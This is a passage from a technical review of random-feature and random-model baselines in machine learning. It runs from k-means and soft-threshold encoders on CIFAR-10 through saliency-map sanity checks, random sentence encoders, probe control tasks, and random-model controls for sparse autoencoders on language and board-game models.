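Here $z_k$ is the distance from the patch to centroid $c^{(k)}$, and $\mu(z)$ is the average distance over all centroids. A centroid farther away than average gets a zero, and a nearer one gets the average minus its own distance. If three centroids lie at distances 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the features are 2, 1 and 0, whereas the hard encoder would give 1, 0 and 0. In practice about half of the triangle features are zero.

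To classify a labeled image, the pipeline computes the features of patches across the image, sums each feature within each quadrant, and passes the sums to a linear support vector machine. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 729 positions for a 6-by-6 patch. With 1,600 features, the classifier receives 6,400 numbers.

All methods in the final comparison used the settings that had worked best on average across methods: whitened patches of 6 by 6 pixels, taken at every position, and 1,600 features unless the table lists a different number. The figures are the percentage of test images classified correctly.

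| Feature learner | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse RBM | 72.4 | 96.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| K-means, hard encoder | 68.6 | 96.9 |
| K-means, triangle encoder | 77.9 | 97.0 |
| K-means, triangle encoder, 4,000 features | 79.6 | 97.2 |

On CIFAR-10, k-means scored 9.3 points higher with the triangle encoder than with the hard encoder, using the same centroids. That difference moved it from below the sparse autoencoder to above it. With 4,000 features, k-means with the triangle encoder reached 79.6 percent, higher than any earlier published result, including the 78.9 percent of a convolutional network with two learned layers. On NORB, all the methods scored within about a point of each other, and Coates and colleagues credited the structure of the network more than any of the learning algorithms.

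### Whitening, step size and the number of features

Before the final comparison, Coates and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on CIFAR-10. Whitening was essential for the clustering methods, which cannot handle correlated pixels. Its effect on the autoencoder and the RBM was ambiguous. Whitening helped the RBM considerably with only 100 features, but the advantage disappeared as features were added. Increasing the number of features from 100 to 1,600 generally improved every method.

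The distance between neighboring patches, called the stride, mattered more than expected. Taking a patch at every second position rather than every position lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and taking one at every fourth lowered it by at least 5. An RBM with a stride of 2 did about as well as hard k-means with a stride of 1. Researchers who used slow methods such as sparse coding, which runs a search for every patch, often chose a larger stride to save time, and could lose more accuracy that way than they gained from the better algorithm. Patch size had a smaller effect. Patches of 6 by 6 pixels worked best overall, perhaps because larger patches have so many possible contents that 1,600 features cannot cover them.

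The computation required for training also limited how carefully the autoencoder could be tuned. Coates and colleagues chose several settings specific to the autoencoder, such as the target average activation, once per patch size instead of repeating the search for every combination of experimental settings. A more thorough search might have narrowed the gap to k-means somewhat.

### Edges from clustering

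Since Olshausen and Field, researchers had taken localized, oriented edges as a sign that a sparse method had discovered something about natural images. On CIFAR-10, the sparse autoencoder and the RBM produced such edges, but so did k-means, as long as the patches were whitened. Its centroids closely resembled the filters of the sparse methods, although k-means has no sparsity penalty and Coates and colleagues had tuned nothing to get this result. Edge-like filters were therefore not evidence that the sparse methods were better. They did not predict accuracy either, since hard k-means used the same centroids as triangle k-means and scored 9.3 points lower.

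*K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse* (Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) later explained the resemblance. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible, and on photographs it finds edges. If these components are sparse, k-means on whitened data finds the same filters. The edges therefore come from the sparse structure of photographs, which quite different algorithms can find once whitening has removed the correlations that hide it.

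### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

The sparse autoencoder and triangle k-means differ in both their dictionaries and their encoders, so the first comparison cannot show which difference accounts for the 4.5 points. The large effect of the k-means encoder suggested that the encoder did. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) tested this by combining every dictionary with every encoder. This is possible because the dictionary $D$ is just a set of vectors, which can be used with a different encoder from that of the method that produced it.

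They made dictionaries of 1,600 unit-length vectors from whitened 6-by-6 color patches, using sparse coding, sparse RBMs, sparse autoencoders (without the autoencoder's offsets) and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a greedy relative of sparse coding. OMP-$k$ adds dictionary vectors to a patch's code one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining error, until the code has $k$ nonzero entries. Training alternates between computing codes and refitting the dictionary. OMP-1, which allows one vector per patch, is a form of k-means that compares patches by dot product instead of distance.

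Coates and Ng built two of the dictionaries without training. They filled one, "random patches", with 1,600 whitened patches copied from the training images, and the other, "random weights", with Gaussian noise.

Among the encoders, the simplest was the soft threshold. For each dictionary vector $d_j$ it computes two features,

$$f_j = \max\big(0,\ d_j^\top x - \alpha\big), \qquad f_{j+K} = \max\big(0,\ -d_j^\top x - \alpha\big).$$

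The dot product measures how well the patch matches the vector. Matches weaker than α become zero and stronger ones shrink by α. The second feature does the same for the pattern with light and dark swapped, so the classifier can weight the two separately. Fawzi, Davies and Frossard (2014), in *Dictionary learning for fast classification based on soft-thresholding*, point out that each half of this encoding is a ReLU layer with the same offset, −α, for every unit. The ReLU encoder of a sparse autoencoder also has this form, but it learns the offsets and usually has weights separate from the dictionary.

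The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 from cross-validation (repeatedly holding out a fifth of the training images for testing), with the best settings for each combination. The "natural" encoder is the one normally used with the training method. For the two untrained dictionaries, it is a soft threshold with α = 0.

| Dictionary | Natural encoder | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold |
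|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 70.5 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches | 76.0 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| OMP-1 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| OMP-10 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

Sparse coding beats OMP-1 by 6.5 points when each uses its natural encoder, but the whole advantage comes from the encoder. When both dictionaries use the sparse coding encoder, OMP-1 is ahead by 0.2 points. The soft threshold, which needs one matrix multiplication and no search, does at least as well as the sparse coding encoder with every dictionary except random weights.

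The sparse autoencoder did not beat random patches copied from the data with any encoder, including two OMP encoders that the table leaves out. With the sparse coding encoder the difference is 0.1 points, too small to count. With the natural encoders it is 1.2 points, or 3.1 using the 72.9 percent that Coates's thesis gives for the autoencoder. The autoencoder's dictionary was still clearly better than random weights, by 2.5 to 4.3 points, so it had learned something useful about the patches.

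On the CIFAR-10 test set, random patches with a soft threshold scored 79.1 percent. Sparse coding used for both training and encoding scored 78.8 percent, and OMP-10 with a soft threshold scored 80.1 percent. The dictionary of random patches contains 172,800 numbers, none of them learned. The only choice beyond the shared pipeline was the threshold, α = 0.25. Enlarging the dictionary raised accuracy more than better training did, since OMP-1 with 6,000 vectors reached 81.5 percent, the best known CIFAR-10 result at the time.

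### Random patches are not random weights

Random weights did noticeably worse, trailing the sparse coding dictionary by 4.5 points with the sparse coding encoder and 5.3 with the soft threshold, and OMP-10 by 5.0 and 6.2 respectively. A dictionary of random patches involves no optimization, but because it is a sample of the data, it contains edges, corners and color boundaries in roughly the same proportions as photographs do, which random weights lack. In current tests on language models, a random frozen decoder corresponds to random weights.

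Whitened patches, like the Gaussian noise used for random weights, have no correlations between pixels and equal variance in every direction. Before scaling to length one, the two dictionaries therefore have the same average and pairwise correlations, so the 4.9 points that separate them with the soft threshold must come mainly from structure beyond pairwise correlations, such as edges. Training adds another 1.3 points, which brings the total gap between random weights and the best dictionary to 6.2. With the sparse coding encoder, copying patches adds 2.6 points and training adds 2.4, so the claim in the paper's abstract that random patches serve "just as well" fits the soft threshold better than it fits sparse coding.

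Even random weights did well by the standards of the time. A linear classifier on raw CIFAR-10 pixels scores 37.3 percent, and the pipeline with random weights and a soft threshold closes about 85 percent of the gap between that score and the best dictionary's in the table. Fixed random filters in the two-stage network of Jarrett and colleagues had scored more than 20 points lower than this pipeline on the same images. However, the 1,600 random weight vectors were applied to whitened inputs, and the whitening is learned from the data.

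On a harder version of NORB, with shifted toys and cluttered backgrounds, the choice of dictionary mattered less. With the sparse coding encoder, random weights scored 93.8 percent, the sparse coding dictionary scored 94.1 percent, and random patches scored 95.0 percent. The random patches score was better than any previously published result. With the soft threshold encoder, all three scores were between 93.1 and 93.6 percent. The sparse coding encoder took more than 7 hours on 40 processor cores, while the soft threshold took 1 hour.

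Coates and Ng attribute the success of random patches to coverage. A dictionary has to cover the input space roughly, so that any patch has a few dictionary vectors near it. Those vectors respond strongly, which indicates where in the space the patch lies. Patches copied from the data are automatically dense where the data are dense, and K-means puts at least one centroid in every crowded region. Once the dictionary covers the space this way, the exact positions of the vectors matter little if there are enough of them.

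Vinyals, Jia and Darrell (2013), in *Why Size Matters*, turned this idea into mathematics. Suppose the dictionary contained every training patch. If the columns of $X$ are the $N$ patches, the soft threshold would then produce an $N$ by $N$ table of features,

$$C = \max\big(0,\ X^\top X - \alpha\big),$$

in which each entry measures how similar two patches are. That table is too large to compute. Choosing $c$ patches as the dictionary amounts to keeping $c$ of its columns, and a standard technique called Nyström sampling can approximate the rest of the table from those. The error is at most $O + M c^{-1/4}$, where $O$ and $M$ depend on the dataset. To halve the second term one needs 16 times as many patches, which fits the observation that accuracy rises with dictionary size and then levels off. Vinyals and colleagues fitted the formula to the accuracies of the two smallest dictionaries,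 and it predicted the shape of the rest of the curve on CIFAR-10 and on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. They had no formal link between the error in the table and classification accuracy, however, so the bound makes the result plausible without proving it.

*Pooling-Invariant Image Feature Learning* (Jia, Vinyals and Darrell, 2013) adds that, in Nyström sampling, choosing columns uniformly at random is known to work well and choosing them by clustering is known to work better. Random patches and OMP-1 follow the same order: with the soft threshold, random patches score 78.1 percent and OMP-1 scores 78.9 percent. The argument does not extend to random weights, because a vector of noise is not a column of the table.

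### Small dictionaries

A dictionary of 1,600 vectors easily covers a space of 108 dimensions. Coates and Ng expected training to matter more for small dictionaries, where each vector must cover a larger region, and later experiments support this. Fawzi and colleagues used the soft threshold to tell pairs of textures apart with dictionaries of 10 to 400 vectors. The training method mattered for bark and wood grain until the dictionary reached about 400 vectors, and for a harder pair of textures at every size they tried. Their own training method told deer from horses in CIFAR-10 with 77 percent accuracy using two dictionary vectors, while k-means did not reach that accuracy with 400.

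That method, though, uses the labels to adjust the dictionary and the classifier together, so its lead over k-means shows the value of training for the task rather than of a better unsupervised learner. Jia and colleagues compared dictionaries learned without labels. They noticed that a k-means dictionary contains many shifted copies of the same edge, which give almost identical values after pooling over a quadrant. They therefore trained a larger k-means dictionary and kept only vectors whose pooled features differed, for example 256 out of 3,200. The reduced dictionary gave better classification than an ordinary k-means dictionary of the same final size.

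Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit, in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, also found that the choice of filters matters when there are few of them. On grayscale CIFAR-10 images, filters learned with a sparsity penalty clearly outperformed a set of 49 random filters. A set of 48 filters hand-designed by other researchers came close to the learned ones, but only after whitening.

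### Few labels

The soft threshold did worse on Caltech-101. For this dataset, Coates and Ng used an existing system that computes SIFT descriptors on a grid over each image and treats them as the patches. They used 30 labeled images per category. The scores have standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

| Dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 67.2 | 66.6 |
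| Random SIFT descriptions | 72.6 | 64.3 |
| Sparse coding | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| OMP-1 | 71.9 | 63.2 |

With the sparse coding encoder, descriptions copied at random from the data score exactly the same as the trained dictionary. Switching to the soft threshold lowers the score of the sparse coding dictionary by 4.9 points and that of the copied descriptions by 8.3. Random weights lose almost nothing and end up ahead of the copied descriptions and OMP-1. The ranking of the dictionaries depends on the encoder, so a test with only one encoder could have made random weights look either better or worse than these alternatives.

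The fixed threshold is part of the trouble, because it lets through many features for some inputs and few for others. When Coates and Ng adjusted α for each input so that exactly 20 features stayed active, much as a TopK encoder does, the score with the sparse coding dictionary rose from 67.7 to 70.1 percent. They attributed the remaining gap to the shortage of labels. To check this, they returned to CIFAR-10, held one easily computed dictionary fixed (OMP-1 according to the paper, random patches according to the thesis) and varied the number of labeled images. The two encoders were equally good with many labels, but sparse coding was much better with few. On STL-10, a similar dataset with 100 labeled training images per class, sparse coding scored 59.0 percent, the soft threshold 54.9 and the triangle encoder of the first study 51.5.

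A plausible reason is that sparse coding already does some of the work that a classifier would otherwise have to learn to do from labels. But the advantage did not appear when Rigamonti and colleagues compared sparse coding with plain convolution, which takes the dot products and omits the search, on Caltech-101 with 15 and 30 labeled images per category. Convolution did at least as well, and accuracy fell as they made the codes sparser. Their system started from pixels instead of SIFT descriptions and clustered the features again before classifying them, so either difference could explain the disagreement. When they added strong random noise to CIFAR-10 images, sparse coding raised accuracy from 60.3 to 63.5 percent, but with weak noise, convolution was slightly better.

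### One step of sparse coding

Coates and Ng treated the soft threshold as a competitor to sparse coding. Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, a report first released with Nando de Freitas in 2012, proved that it is the first step of an algorithm for sparse coding itself. The version of the problem in question allows no negative entries in the code:

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k .$$

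Proximal gradient descent, a standard method for such problems, repeats two operations. It first moves the code in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error fastest, from $z$ to $z + D^\top(x - Dz)$ if the step size is 1. Then it subtracts λ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero. Starting from a code of all zeros, $Dz$ is zero, so the first operation gives $D^\top x$ and the second gives

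$$z_k = \max\big(0,\ d_k^\top x - \lambda\big),$$

which is the soft threshold with α = λ. Adding the reversed vectors $-d_k$ to the dictionary produces the two-sided version. The step size is unimportant here, because a shorter first step only multiplies all the features by the same constant.

In the earlier example, with the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and the input (3.08, 3.94), the dot products were 3.08, 3.94 and 5.00, so with λ = 1 the soft threshold gives (2.08, 2.94, 4.00). The remaining steps would change this to the exact solution, (0, 0, 4). The third vector alone reconstructs most of the input, and adding either of the others would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. The full algorithm accounts for this overlap through the term $Dz$, which is zero in the first step. The soft threshold computes each feature independently, but its strongest feature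 is the same as in the exact solution.

The triangle encoder is a close relative. If one replaces the distances in its formula with squared distances and gives all centroids length one, Denil shows that it becomes

$$f_k(x) = 2\max\Big(0,\ c^{(k)\top} x - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i c^{(i)\top} x\Big).$$

This is twice a soft threshold whose α is the average dot product for that input. Both simple encoders that did well in 2011 are therefore rough approximations to sparse coding, which helps explain why they kept pace with it. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) still described it as unclear when such features can reliably replace the true sparse code.

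Denil also tested whether more steps give better features, using 1,600 k-means centroids on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Centroids worked better than whitened patches or noise in every trial. Three proximal algorithms gave nearly the same accuracy after a few steps, with best scores on CIFAR-10 between 77.3 and 77.5 percent. With two of them, accuracy was lower after many steps than after one. Denil had chosen λ to suit one step, and the best value for a fully solved problem is usually different, so this result does not show that exact sparse codes are worse.

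The one-step features had the best classification accuracy in these tests and the worst reconstruction error. A different setting of one algorithm reconstructed the patches most accurately of all those Denil tried, but its features gave lower classification accuracy. Reconstruction error, which sparse coding and sparse autoencoders both minimize in training, was a poor guide to how useful the features were for recognizing objects.

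## Random-model controls between 2012 and 2024

In 2012, a deep convolutional network trained on labeled images won the ImageNet competition, and researchers in object recognition turned from single-layer feature learners to large supervised networks. Researchers still compared trained systems with random-weight ones in a few areas: deep image classifiers, visual explanations, sentence encoders and, in 2023 and 2024, some of the first sparse autoencoders for language models. Depending on the task, the random system did almost as well as the trained one or no better than chance.

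### Random layers on ImageNet

ImageNet has 1.28 million labeled training images in 1,000 classes, or about 1,300 per class, compared with 30 in the Caltech-101 experiments. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested whether Jarrett and colleagues' near-tie between random and learned filters would hold on this much data. Their eight-layer network, modeled on the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified 57.5 percent of images correctly when all layers were trained. They then gave the lowest layers random weights, froze them and trained only the layers above. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more.

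Freezing layers can lower accuracy even when the layers are trained. Yosinski and colleagues froze the lowest layers of a trained network and retrained the rest from scratch on the same images. Accuracy dropped when they froze three to six layers, and dropped most with four or five. Neighboring layers had apparently adapted to each other in ways that new layers could not relearn. Accuracy stayed the same with one or two frozen layers, so freezing does not explain why accuracy drops when one or two layers are random.

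Even features learned for a different task outperform random ones. Yosinski and colleagues divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects, trained a network on one half, froze its lower layers and trained the rest on the other half. Accuracy fell by up to 25 points, compared with 8 when both halves were random mixtures of classes, but was still higher than with random filters.

Besides being deeper, the ImageNet network used ReLU and max pooling, while the best networks of Jarrett and colleagues used absolute values and average pooling. Random filters had already done badly on Caltech-101 with max pooling and no rectification. ReLU discards negative responses instead of making them positive, so it only partly replaces absolute-value rectification. Training also failed to converge when the first three layers were random. Yosinski and colleagues thought that other layer sizes or initial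 weights might do much better, and called their result one new data point.

They also suspected that Caltech-101 had made random filters look better than they were, because trained filters overfit its few images. They tested their own network for overfitting by training it on smaller samples of ImageNet. Accuracy was 55.2 percent with the full 1,300 images per class, 54.1 with 1,000, 47.6 with 500 and 38.4 with 250. Going from 1,000 to 1,300 images added only about a point, which suggests little overfitting at full size. With 5 to 100 images per class, the network did not learn at all. None of these runs had random layers, so they do not show how small the dataset would have to be for random layers to match trained ones. But the ImageNet result is consistent with those on NORB and CIFAR-10, where random filters also did worse than trained ones when labels were plentiful.

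### Randomized networks and saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to mark the parts of an image that led a classifier to its answer. Researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced the classifier's learned weights with random values and checked whether the maps changed. If a map stays the same, it cannot explain anything the network learned.

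The simplest map is the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, where $S(x)$ is the network's score for a class. It gives the change in the score for a small change in each pixel. Other methods modify it:

- **Gradient times input** multiplies each entry by the value of the pixel. Integrated gradients does something similar, but first averages the gradient over images between a blank one and the real one.
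- **Guided backpropagation** sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU.
- **GradCAM** uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

The main test used Inception v3, a deep ImageNet classifier. Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, from output to input, and after each step compared the new map of an image with the original map. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They measured similarity with rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels by importance, and with two standard measures of image similarity. When they compared a gradient map with a map of pure noise, the scores were within 0.002 of zero on all of these measures.

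Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the gradient and GradCAM maps, but the maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed even when every weight was random. In a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave practically the same picture with trained and random weights. Gradient times input and integrated gradients fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with those of the original maps stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps no longer distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it, but a person looking at them could easily have missed this.

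Multiplying by the input explains part of the resemblance. The product is zero wherever a pixel is zero, as in the background of a handwritten digit, so the digit's shape appears whatever the weights are.

The architecture can also produce plausible maps without training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network much like the one that Saxe and colleagues had analyzed, with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

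$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region all the $a$ are equal, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge some of them switch, and the gradient changes. For instance, let a long row of pixels have brightness 1 and then brightness 2, and let the filter be (0.5, 0.2, −0.4), chosen arbitrarily. The response is positive everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where it is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.1. The gradient is therefore 0.3 in both flat parts, but −0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 at the last two dark pixels and the first bright one. The map has found the edge with a filter that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues noted that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no model at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

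In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks classified new images no better than chance. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a normally trained network, but guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit.

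Passing these tests is a minimal requirement, since a map that changes with the weights can still be wrong. Whether a method fails may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, because its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It may have failed before because a correct explanation is hard to tell apart from a plain outline when the image contains a single object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) largely confirmed the original pattern, in that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

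The control did become common in this field. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the tests among the ways to evaluate a method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomization to a new image classifier.

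### Random sentence encoders

In natural language processing, a sentence encoder turns a sentence's word embeddings, one vector per word, into a single vector. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) compared two well-known trained encoders, InferSent and SkipThought, with random ones. InferSent was trained on a large set of sentence pairs that people had labeled by whether one sentence implies the other. SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict the neighboring sentences in books.

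The random encoders kept the pretrained word embeddings and randomized everything after them. The simplest multiplied each embedding by the same random matrix and pooled the results over the sentence. The second was a randomly weighted LSTM, a network that processes words in order and updates an internal state. The third, an echo state network, also processes words in order, but its random weights are scaled so that the influence of earlier words fades. For every encoder, Wieting and Kiela trained only a logistic regression on the sentence vectors.

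The table gives the average score over ten standard tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Eight of the scores are percent accuracy and two are correlations times 100. The other columns give percent accuracy on three probing tasks: recognizing which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, detecting whether two adjacent words have been swapped, and detecting whether two clauses have been swapped.

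| Encoder | Ten tasks | Word content | Swapped words | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word embeddings | 79.9 | 87.5 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Random projection | 81.8 | 97.1 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Random LSTM | 81.8 | 94.1 | 55.2 | 63.1 |
| Random echo state network | 82.7 | 92.4 | 62.9 | 60.3 |
| InferSent | 84.5 | 93.5 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| SkipThought | 82.4 | 79.9 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

Wieting and Kiela compared InferSent and SkipThought with the best random encoder for each task. On average, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher and SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. The SkipThought comparison is somewhat unfair because SkipThought used older word embeddings. The echo state network outperformed the other random encoders, probably because it had more settings to tune.

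An encoder's apparent benefit comes partly from the length of its output. The pooled embeddings have 300 entries and the InferSent vectors have 4,096, so the classifier on top of InferSent has many more weights to train. A random projection to 4,096 entries removes this difference and closes about 40 percent of the gap to InferSent. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommended comparing a new encoder with a random projection of the same size or a random version of itself, not just with pooled embeddings.

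The probing tasks show where training helps. Random encoders do very well on word content because the embeddings supply that information. A random projection with pooling ignores word order, so it scores at chance on detecting swapped words. Random networks that read the words in order do better on that task, and the echo state network beats InferSent, but SkipThought beats every random encoder on both tasks that depend on order. This advantage mostly did not show up on the ten standard tasks. Wieting and Kiela quote Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who had popularized random features in machine learning, as saying that when random features work, one can conclude either that they are powerful or that the problem was trivial.

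### Random labels for probes

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can add knowledge that the network lacks. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by randomizing the labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe takes a word's vector and assigns one of 45 tags. In the matching control task, each distinct word receives one random tag and keeps it in every sentence. "Run" might always have tag 17, whether it is a noun or a verb. The random tags have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

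The vectors came from ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers that read the text in both directions. On the first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3 percent. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the larger one 92.8. The larger probe can memorize almost any labels, so its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered tagging accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not help on the tagging task.

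Hewitt and Liang combined the control task with a random model, which kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but passed them through an untrained recurrent network. The table also includes a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. For this task they used a bilinear probe, which compares pairs of words.

| Vectors | Tagging accuracy | Tagging selectivity | Dependency accuracy | Dependency selectivity |
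|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 6.2 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer tags parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately than a probe on the untrained network. The probe on the untrained network works largely by recognizing words, most of which usually have the same tag wherever they appear. Words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so the probe there must be using something else to do as well, presumably a representation of the part of speech itself. A trained and a random model can therefore get similar accuracy even though they contain different information. On the dependency task, where knowing the word is less useful, accuracy alone shows a clear gap.

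Zhang and Bowman had already found in 2018 that trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones on tagging when the probe had fewer labels, since a probe needs many examples to memorize words. In object recognition, more labels had widened the gap between trained and random filters because the labels were used to train the filters. In tagging, the labels train only the probe, which can make up for a poor representation if it has enough of them.

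*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to how selectivity is interpreted. It introduced a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real tagging. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the same paper indicated the opposite. The suggested reason is that the representation may also help with the control task, so random labels do not guarantee that all of the control accuracy comes from the probe. Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, presents them as a baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted them to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using random labels tied to positions in the model's reasoning instead of to words.

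### A shuffled one-layer transformer

As with the probes, the latents in Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer, which left the distribution of individual weights unchanged but destroyed their arrangement. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model.

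Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a period. Others were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as code or LaTeX, and Bricken and colleagues could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens does.

They reached this verdict by inspection and reported no score for it, although they published the latents for readers to check. The paper's scores compare the trained model's latents with its neurons. A team member rated both for interpretability, out of a maximum of 14 points, without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. In another test, the language model Claude used a latent's description to pick out the tokens that the latent makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time, compared with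 58 percent for neurons and 50 percent for guessing. Including the shuffled model in the same tests would have shown how much these results depend on training.

Single-token latents don't clearly indicate a random model, because Bricken and colleagues also found many in the trained model when the dictionary was small. They explained these latents as merged versions of finer features. A latent that is active only on the token "span" is very easy to describe, so a random model full of such latents could score well on an auto-interpretability test.

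The paper also makes a separate argument that ties the latents more closely to the model. The autoencoder is trained on activations, without information about how the model uses them afterward. One latent was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. Removing it from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at a high value made the model produce Arabic. If a latent only reflected patterns in the data, there would be no reason for its effect on the output to match its meaning so well. Bricken and colleagues say they chose the latents they studied most closely because those latents were easy to analyze.

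They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and matched each latent to the most correlated latent in the other model. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. This makes it less likely that the latents are specific to one training run. But both models learned from the same text, so the latents could match because of the text rather than because of how the models process it.

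The control covered one small model with a 128-dimensional residual stream. It also randomized all the weight matrices, and the result may depend on that. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained only the embeddings and output layer of two-layer transformers and left the layers between them random. These models solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly, and some of their attention patterns were interpretable. Random inner layers can support a good deal of computation if the layers around them are trained.

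### Board games with a known answer

Researchers can list the features a model should have for a board game, but not for text. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two eight-layer transformers that predict the next move from a written record of the game. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The records contain only the moves, but earlier work had found that linear probes could read the position of the pieces from both models' activations.

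Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 512-entry residual stream after the sixth layer of chess and Othello models. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly initialized copy of each model. They checked the latents against a list of facts of the form "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128.

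The first of their two scores, coverage, looks for the best single latent for each fact. It treats a latent as a detector that is on when its value exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum, and computes

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Precision is how often the fact is true when the latent is on, and recall is how often the latent is on when the fact is true. Coverage is the highest $F_1$ that any latent reaches for each fact, averaged over all facts. Even latents with no relation to the board give a coverage above zero. For example, if a fact is true in a fifth of all positions, an unrelated latent that is on in half of all positions has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.29.

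Board reconstruction instead measures how much of the whole position the latents reveal together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues recorded every fact that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever at least one latent indicating it was on, and computed the $F_1$ of the predicted board. The table gives the best result for each method.

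| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random models give almost no reliable information about the board, so the reconstruction scores of 0.85 and 0.95 depend on what the trained models learned. Coverage differs less between the random and trained models, especially in Othello, where the random model scores about half as high as the trained one. The linear probes show that the activations contain nearly the whole board and that the autoencoders missed some of it.

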